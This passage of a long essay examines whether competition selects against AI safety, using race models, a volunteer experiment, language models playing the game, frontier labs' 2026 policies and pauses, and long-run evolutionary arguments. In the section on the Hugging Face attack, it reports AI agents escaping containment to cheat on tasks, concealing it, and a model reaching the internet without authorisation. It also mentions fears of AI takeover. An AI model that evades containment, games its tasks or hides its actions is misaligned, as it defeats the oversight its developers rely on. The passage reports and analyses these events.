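A simplified calculation that counts only the prize gives the same two thresholds that Han and colleagues derive for short races. Suppose two safe developers share the prize and each earns 1 per unit of time. Two unsafe developers also share it, but they finish v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so each earns v(1 − p). An unsafe developer racing against a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 2v(1 − p), while the safe one earns nothing.

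Developers as a group do better if everyone is safe when 1 is greater than v(1 − p), which means that

p > 1 − 1/v

But safety may still fail to spread. Suppose that half of the developers are safe and half are unsafe, and each races one rival of each kind. A safe developer earns 1 + 0 in total, while an unsafe one earns 2v(1 − p) + v(1 − p). Safety does better only when

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe strategies spread even though all developers would earn more if everyone were safe, so a rule that enforces safety would benefit them. At p = 60%, for example, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.6 each, but an unsafe developer that meets a safe one earns 1.2. Above 78%, safe strategies spread without a rule, because unsafe developers lose their own earnings too often. Below 33%, unsafe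 strategies spread and raise developers' average earnings, so enforcing safety would make developers worse off.

Safe and conditionally safe strategies take over more easily in long races. At p = 60%, unsafe developers dominate a short race but not a long one. Conditional safety helps because an unsafe developer gains little from its head start if its rival soon becomes unsafe too. In some long races with low risk, Han and colleagues find that developers are more cautious than is good for them, and that a regulator should encourage them to take risks.

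These results support the weak selection claim and count against the inevitability claim, but only within the model. As in the worked example with firms, the outcome depends on how much risk the reckless bear themselves. Han and colleagues report that their findings hold if participants in the race share the setbacks. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. If unsafe development also hurt bystanders, a rule could benefit society at risks well below 33%.

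In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that a single rule for all AI races would work badly, and that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. To follow that advice, a regulator would have to estimate how long a race will last and how dangerous it is, but Han and colleagues point out that people can seldom predict a technology's effects before they have developed and widely adopted it.

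### Volunteers in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a race of this kind into an online game. Paired volunteers each ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half.

Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in the short run. Each player received 1 point for the round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player received 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players received 50 each.

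Only the winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% risk if the maximum was 60%.

Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the following expected earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

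| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe, against a safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, against a safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe, against an unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is hard to call reckless, because two unsafe players expect to earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, two safe players do far better. Safe is then the better of these two fixed strategies against a safe rival, but Unsafe is still better against an unsafe one.

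Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk to be related to how often that player chose Unsafe. They measured this appetite by offering players a choice of gambles before the race. Both predictions failed. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

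The researchers added the 10% group after players behaved differently from the original model's predictions. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the differences between the groups could have been due to chance.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

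After both predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Findings from such a search need more caution than the results of tests planned in advance, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that arose by chance.

The best-supported finding is that players copied their rivals. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just chosen it. In the analysis planned beforehand, the estimate was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The planned analysis gives each pair its own baseline, so part of the apparent copying in the first analysis may reflect that some pairs were more reckless than others throughout.

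The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. A significant effect in the other direction appears only in an analysis that includes each player's first choice and lets the effect of position depend on both players' choices in the previous round. In that analysis, being a full step further ahead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players have just chosen Safe. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, the model estimates that being further ahead raises those odds.

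Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so their position in the race is also partly a result of earlier recklessness. A habitually reckless player will often be in the lead and keep choosing Unsafe, even if the lead has no influence on the choice. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results do not show that one round's events cause the next round's choices.

The experiment also cannot show that competition made people more reckless, because every volunteer had a rival. A player who chose Unsafe risked only their own earnings, so the experiment does not test what people do when others would bear the harm, as when a garage passes a polluting car. The closest thing to a loss for others was that an unsafe player might take the prize from a safe one.

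### What the game rewards

To help explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game. It has the three strategies from the earlier model and a fourth, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous choice. If developers reliably copy whoever earns more, always choosing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%. Starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival does best at 60%, and conditional safety does best at 90%.

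A strategy of always choosing Safe never prevails, because a rival can exploit it at little risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe thereafter beats an always-safe rival by half a step. The chance of a setback is only 10%, so this player expects to earn about 99 points, compared with 59 from always choosing Safe and sharing the prize.

When the private risk is 90%, conditional safety succeeds because coming second earns more than winning. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using conditional safety falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so they never win and never face a setback. Over nine rounds they earn 16.6 points, while the winner's expected score is 11.8.

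The volunteers' play varied with risk much less than the model predicts. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the model and reports that, at the main setting, its predicted rates of Unsafe play are 99% at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. The volunteers' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the volunteers more closely only by assuming that success has little influence on which strategies people copy. This is not surprising, since each volunteer played only one race, so none could learn from an earlier setback. A high private risk may eventually make people more careful, but this experiment was too short to test that.

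### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, including the two researchers who ran the volunteer experiment, also had seven AI language models play the game. In the main comparison, each model played against a copy of itself at all three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
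| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human volunteers | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The models responded to risk very differently, which these averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is roughly the strategy with the highest payoff when both players use the same one. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe at 10% and still chose it 54% of the time at 90%. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time whatever the risk.

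The volunteers were also more varied than any one model. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group games with similar sequences of moves in the first five rounds. The volunteers' games appeared in all eleven groups, while three groups contained 95% of GPT-5-nano's games and two contained all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average rate as the volunteers but did not play like them. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of a volunteer's next choice but one of the worst predictors of GPT-5.4-nano's.

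The instructions sometimes affected the models' choices more than the risks did. In some games Pham and colleagues described the executive running the company as anything from very risk-averse to very risk-seeking. Moving from the first extreme to the second raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human volunteers' measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played, but that was a different kind of test, because the volunteers weren't told what sort of executive to be.

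It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main test of understanding on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected earnings. The larger models may do much better. But a model that rarely chooses Unsafe could be reacting to the word "unsafe" as easily as weighing the risks, so a low rate of Unsafe choices is poor evidence of how it would behave when making real decisions.

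Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually increase the danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%, so neither rate rose steadily as players were added. This is a weak test of the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of language model, risk and number of players, and adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

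Race position is hard to interpret in the larger races. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the description favoured risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues think this happened because the players who had already taken the most risks were more likely to be leading.

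### Competition and moral behaviour

Laboratory experiments on other kinds of competition have given inconclusive results about whether it makes people behave worse, possibly because researchers test the same idea with very different games. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, examined this by inviting independent research teams to design their own experiments on the question and comparing the results of 45 designs.

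The estimated effects varied substantially more than chance differences between samples of people would explain, so some of the variation must come from the designs, including how researchers create competition and what they count as moral behaviour. Huber and colleagues conclude that any single design is a limited guide to the general question.

This helps explain how competition could make players more generous in Francois and colleagues' public goods game, which rewarded generosity, while many volunteers took large risks in a race that rewarded speed. Small changes to the race might also change players' behaviour. Giving some players no rival would show whether competition itself makes people take more risks, and making setbacks cost a bystander money would show whether people are more careful with others' losses than with their own.

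## AI developers under competitive pressure

The volunteers in the race experiment played one short game for a couple of pounds, while companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, compete for years with billions of dollars at stake. These companies can also watch one another, make public promises and ask governments for rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published policies and statements that show how rivals affect their decisions about safety.

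### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. The new version let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

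Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under both policies, a company could adapt to a less careful competitor by lowering its own standards, even if it had lost no customers to that competitor. The policies are good evidence that the companies feel this pressure, since a company has little reason to write an exception it never expects to want. But they are not evidence that either company has weakened a safeguard because of a rival.

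A policy of being careful as long as rivals are can also keep companies cautious, as conditional safety did in some of the race models, but only if each company can see how careful its rivals are. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House accord

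In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, says the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Hugging Face bore the direct harm, but the attack also set back OpenAI, which paused some of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August.

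*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. Reuters reported the same month that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

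On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan for slowing the whole industry. He admitted that the Hugging Face attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He argued that current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

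His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within 24 hours, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow down.

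The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says they could publish their findings, subject to limits for confidentiality and security. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. They also resemble INPO's visiting inspectors, though INPO could turn to a regulator that could close a plant. Evaluators will have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat if the lab can choose, pay and dismiss them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that evaluators have not yet received full employee-like access, partly because the labs want to protect trade secrets.

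On 29 September President Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump had resisted the calls to slow down, so the accord shows how much restraint the companies could promise without slowing down.

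### The statements of 30 November

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as a promise to pace development only if the rest of the industry does the same. By that account, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build better AI. Anthropic also warns in the filing that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

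Five weeks later Anthropic announced a delay that did not depend on its rivals. It had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that gives two main purposes for the delay, which were to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

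Anthropic moved dozens of people from capabilities work to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over a hundred more, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The company might extend the training delay if it was not satisfied by January, but smaller research projects would continue. It also held back the general release of some models until it could better detect misuse.

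In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to turn such steps into law. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on self-improvement and the pace of development. A regulator could stop a company from training or releasing a model that failed the safety requirements. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version of this rule, with an exemption for safety research.

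Suppose a lab needs 180 days to build each new model when its latest model helps, and works at two thirds of that speed when only the older one helps. Each day it waits to use the latest model then loses a third of a day's work. A 14-day wait makes the next model about five days late, and a 90-day wait makes it 30 days late. If only one lab waited 90 days each time, it would fall three months behind after three models. It could then lose its whole lead, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every lab waited 90 days each time, they would all finish their third model three months later, and none would lose its place.

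Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have obeyed the new rules. Companies would then bear more of the loss themselves. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic might survive a bill for a few hundred billion dollars, while a small reckless rival would go bankrupt and leave its victims with most of the loss.

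Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but proposed limits on how much more capable than people AI may become. OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It argued that without common standards, progress risks "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. This argument is very close to the weak selection claim.

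OpenAI wants companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. UA.News adds that OpenAI does not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company could therefore support the standards in public and ignore them at little risk.

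### Objections to the slowdown

Critics disagree about whether the companies have gone too far or hardly slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the pause happened, since no outsider saw the original date or will see when training starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

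Some evidence suggests the delay was real. The October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts this, but points out that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so the products it was selling that quarter arrived as usual.

Plaintiffs in an antitrust suit call the slowdown an illegal agreement between competitors. Customers can lose when rival companies agree to hold back better products. American law generally forbids such agreements but allows companies to make similar decisions independently. A company that pauses alone therefore takes little legal risk but falls behind its rivals. Companies that pause together reduce that disadvantage but may be sued. Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need government support,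 and proposed limited antitrust exemptions for work on safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. A law that bound every company would avoid the problem because the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to obtain rules that would favour it over its competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. Critics gained another argument in October 2026 with the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture happens slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and are largely wary of the industry.

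Sacks's concern is reasonable even if Anthropic is sincere, because audits and evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a small one. But rules can favour established firms and still reduce danger, as Alaska's halibut quotas seem to have done. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would also spare most small companies.

Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving AI. thezvi criticises Amodei's strategy of staying near the front of the field and persuading others to copy Anthropic's safety practices, because rivals may copy its speed as well.

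Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a lab thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands but only a 60% chance in a rival's, stopping alone makes the world more dangerous. This is a fair argument for one lab, but two competing labs can each believe that AI is safer in their own hands. At most one of them can be right, yet neither will stop. If slowing down together would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90% whichever finished first, both should prefer that to the race.

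The White House worries mainly about China, and ABC News reports that it does not want the United States to lose its edge. Amodei shares part of this fear. He rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would shrink such a lead by 12% to 23% if Chinese companies kept to their own pace. But Anthropic spent some of the time making its weights harder to steal, and a single theft could shrink the lead by far more than six weeks. A lab may therefore protect its competitive position by being careful about security, just as caution also made the worker-managed firms productive.

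### Have the cautious companies lost ground?

Selection against caution would mean that customers, money, staff or technical leadership moved from companies that held back to companies that did not. The record of 2026 offers several occasions to look for this:

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February to June | Anthropic | release of its Mythos model | about four months |
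| August | OpenAI | some of its training | two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | training of its most capable models | until it had better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | shelved |
| November | Anthropic | pre-training of its next model | at least six weeks |

The delay of Mythos is the most promising case for the selection claim, because enough time has passed for an effect to appear. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, but thezvi calls this a disappointing quarter in which Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI and others. If the selection claim is true, we would expect a company that gave up part of its lead to then lose ground to competitors.

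However, thezvi says the quarter was weak because many people disliked several of Anthropic's newer models, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and the way Fable retained data caused problems. OpenAI was also pausing some of its own work during the same months, so any customers who switched to it were moving to another company that had slowed down. Amodei has a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice, which may bias his estimate of the lost lead.

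The November delay has not had time to affect sales, because nobody could have bought the delayed model before 2027, but its cost could be large. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue on any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. That is probably an overestimate, because the company can keep improving its existing products. The gap would stay at 16%, because a single delay postpones growth without permanently slowing it. Repeated delays are more dangerous to a careful company, because each one widens the gap.

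Investors have not clearly punished caution either. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, but they fell across the industry, which suggests that investors expected every company to slow down rather than that they were moving their money to reckless ones. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News describes as the largest share sale in history. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

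Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches points out that some index funds had to buy the shares by the end of that day. Careful readers of the prospectus had also known about a delay for five weeks, so the price may already have reflected it. OpenAI postponed its own share sale, citing safety. The company chose to give up that chance to raise money, so the postponement does not show that investors had refused to fund it.

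Competition for staff may even favour caution. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and thezvi warns that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices because they think this will help them get hired. Anthropic lost Coxon, who resigned because he thought the company was too reckless.

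With so few companies, even a clear result would be weak evidence. Suppose the two more cautious of four frontier companies both grow more slowly than the other two. If caution had no effect, this would happen by chance one time in six. With eight companies split evenly, the equivalent result would happen by chance one time in seventy. Watching the same four companies for several more quarters would help less than it seems, because a company with a popular product or a cheap supply of computer chips tends to keep that advantage.

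*Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes a broader selection claim from an OpenAI employee who writes as roon. He says that betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for any organisation over the last few decades, and that organisations end up devoting more and more of themselves to speeding up AI, whatever their original goals. He does not say how many organisations made the same bet and failed. A company can also invest heavily in AI and still test its models carefully, so the success of organisations that bet on AI does not necessarily show that competition favours recklessness.

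There is better evidence that developers adapt to their rivals, becoming either less cautious or more. The 2025 and 2026 policies allow for less caution when rivals are less careful or too close behind. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within a day. A company gives up much less by copying a promise than by copying a delay. OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic's example made it more careful.

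### Who can afford to wait

Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. He thinks neither company wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. Anthropic's delay is evidence against a strict version of this view, since it began without an agreement, although OpenAI had also paused by then. Amodei may have judged that his company could lose six weeks and still be competitive.

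If so, restraint may be possible only for companies with a comfortable lead, as the February policy implied. The leading company can lose some time and still finish first, but one in third place falls further behind. Amodei thinks a company in second place can also persuade others to copy its safety practices, though with less force. The best-documented pauses of 2026 were by two leading companies, so they cannot show whether a struggling company would have done the same.

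Having money also makes it easier for a company to pause. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about $131 billion when it filed its prospectus, but it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Many of these costs are fixed, while customers mostly pay for what they use, so a slowdown in sales could leave even a rich company short of cash. The spending that keeps a company ahead also makes a long pause harder to afford.

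Pauses can also use up a company's lead. If a company is three months ahead of a rival that never slows down, two six-week delays let the rival catch up. A policy that requires pauses only when the company has a significant lead would stop requiring them before then. A US law that delayed every company by the same six weeks would preserve leads among American companies, but their lead over Chinese companies would still shrink unless those companies slowed down too.

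## Competition over the very long term

The race models describe contests that somebody soon wins. Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote one of them, considered competition lasting thousands or millions of years in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Over that time, an advantage too small to matter in a decade can decide the outcome. Bostrom argued that evolution could keep producing more capable beings while gradually eliminating everything that makes life worth living. He concluded that under some conditions only ending competition at the highest level could prevent this, which comes close to the inevitability claim.

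### Beings that spend nothing on themselves

Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it more efficiently. In the end only the programs remain, trading with one another in a rich and complicated economy, and possibly none of them is conscious. In the other scenario, the minds that prosper do nothing but work. Bostrom calls the losers eudaemonic agents, after the Greek word for flourishing. They spend part of their resources on things like friendship and art, so they have less to invest in growth.

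Like caution, enjoying life slows growth. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One invests everything and grows 5% a year, while the other gives up a little growth to enjoy itself.

| Yearly growth given up | Share of total wealth after 100 years | Share after 500 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 48% | 38% |
| 1 percentage point | 28% | 0.8% |

After 500 years, even the group in the last row would be more than 300 million times as rich as when it started. Bostrom therefore distinguishes between being outcompeted in the sense that a group's share shrinks while its wealth grows, and in the sense that the group dwindles in absolute terms. The first does little harm as long as there is plenty for everyone. But growth has to stop eventually, because the matter and energy within reach are limited. A group that owns 99% of everything also may not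 respect the property of a group that owns 1%.

Perhaps enjoyment brings enough competitive benefit to offset its drawbacks, as caution did in the worker-managed firms. Humour, music and art evolved in a competitive world, possibly because displays of wit and skill are hard to fake and so attract mates and allies. Bostrom replies that advanced minds might find ways to prove their abilities that take fewer resources, though nobody knows whether they would.

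Eudaemonic agents could also try to protect themselves with rules, such as taxing members of their community who only work and subsidising the others, but the community would then grow more slowly than outsiders without such rules. Bostrom therefore thinks that only a singleton could control evolution permanently. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that almost everyone follows and that provides for its own enforcement. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He favours a good one because it would solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

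### A race for the stars

The economist Robin Hanson had already modelled such a contest in detail in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In his model, colonists spread outwards through space. They land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights in places nobody has reached. The colonists differ in what they want, and each colony makes its own decisions. Hanson asks what the colonists at the frontier will be like after a very long time.

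Suppose a new colony could build one seed immediately, and the number it could build doubles every ten years. Each seed travels for a century and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the journey. A colony that launches after 100 years sends 1,024 seeds, and on average one of them founds a new colony. A colony that waits 200 years sends about a million, and about a thousand succeed. The patient colony has far more offspring, but its lineage advances only every 300 years, while the hasty one advances every 200. After a few generations, only hasty colonies are at the frontier.

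Hanson's first result is that, at a stable frontier, an average of only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another. If more than one survived, some colonists could give up a few offspring to travel faster, and they would become the new frontier. Random delays make some descendants of the frontier colonists fall behind, where they multiply and fill much of the space the frontier has passed. If these descendants keep their ancestors' values, they will hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build what Hanson calls "stable long-lasting civilizations".

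These colonists are reckless, but selection at the frontier removes only the kinds of care that slow them down. Hanson finds that they would wait any length of time for an investment whose returns kept up with the wave. They would also put a great deal of their resources into making their seeds tougher. If a seed faces a constant risk of destruction along the way and has a one in a trillion chance of surviving, doubling its toughness raises that chance to one in a million, and doubling it again raises it to one in a thousand.

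Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling in a "cosmic commons" but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light. He suggests a wave of such colonists could have passed our part of the galaxy long ago without leaving much trace. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found nothing blocking even 1% of their light. But we would see the same thing if no colonists had ever come, so the survey is very weak evidence for the model.

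The trunks also bear on the fear that careful societies would be left with nothing. Hanson admits that he mostly neglected slower waves of colonists with different values. A second wave from the same place, travelling at 79% of the first one's speed, would have covered about half as much space at any given time. If its members wanted starlight and long lives instead of speed, they might find most of what they needed still there.

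The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman expected selection to work in the opposite direction. They thought aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to colonise the galaxy. This is selection through private loss, as when a disaster ruins only the reckless firm that caused it. It could work while a civilisation lives on one planet. Once it has spread to a thousand stars, a war that destroys everything around one of them leaves the other 999, so aggression is less dangerous to the aggressor.

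Hanson's result depends on the number of generations, because selection acts in each one. *Space races* points out that his colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances, and that very long trips would mean few. Crossing 100,000 light-years takes 10,000 generations in hops of 10 light-years but only ten in hops of 10,000. If a trait gives its carriers a 1% advantage in each generation, their numbers relative to others grow by about 10% over ten generations, but over 10,000 they are multiplied by a number with 44 digits. A society that sent its first probes a very long way could therefore spread across the galaxy with its values largely intact.

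If nobody limits the number of generations, evolution determines the outcome. Hanson (2003) wrote in an online discussion that without unified control over the universe there is "no such thing as taking over evolution" over long periods. This supports Bostrom's claim that nothing short of a singleton would be enough, although Hanson was not recommending one.

### Which contests an agreement can end

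The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk that discussions of this subject often confuse two problems. In one, competition leaves every participant worse off by its own standards. For example, two countries may build huge arsenals when both would prefer small ones and spend the money on something else. Everyone wants a way out, so a credible agreement can end the contest. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

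In other contests, one side wants what the competition produces. Carlsmith imagines agents that value only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, which he calls locusts. He contrasts them with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as it can, a stock example of a powerful agent with a pointless goal. If two paperclip makers each burn half of every galaxy they reach to get to the next one sooner, both end up with half the paperclips they could have had, so they would gladly agree to slow down. Locusts would refuse that agreement because they have no use for a galaxy other than burning it to expand.

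Carlsmith gives Hanson's race to colonise space as a standard example of a competitive problem that agreement could solve. This description fits the start of the race better than the end. The first colonists may want many different things and regret the waste, but in Hanson's account selection eventually fills the frontier with colonists who primarily value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". It is too late to bargain by then, because the colonists have become very like locusts.

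An agreement would therefore have to come early. Hanson (2008) similarly writes that our descendants' behaviour in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during "a crucial era". Enforcement also gets harder once the first probes have left. If a probe leaves at half the speed of light and its opponents send a pursuer ten years later at 60%, the pursuer needs another 50 years to catch up. No pursuer can catch a probe that is already travelling at the maximum possible speed.

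### Copying the winner and spending later

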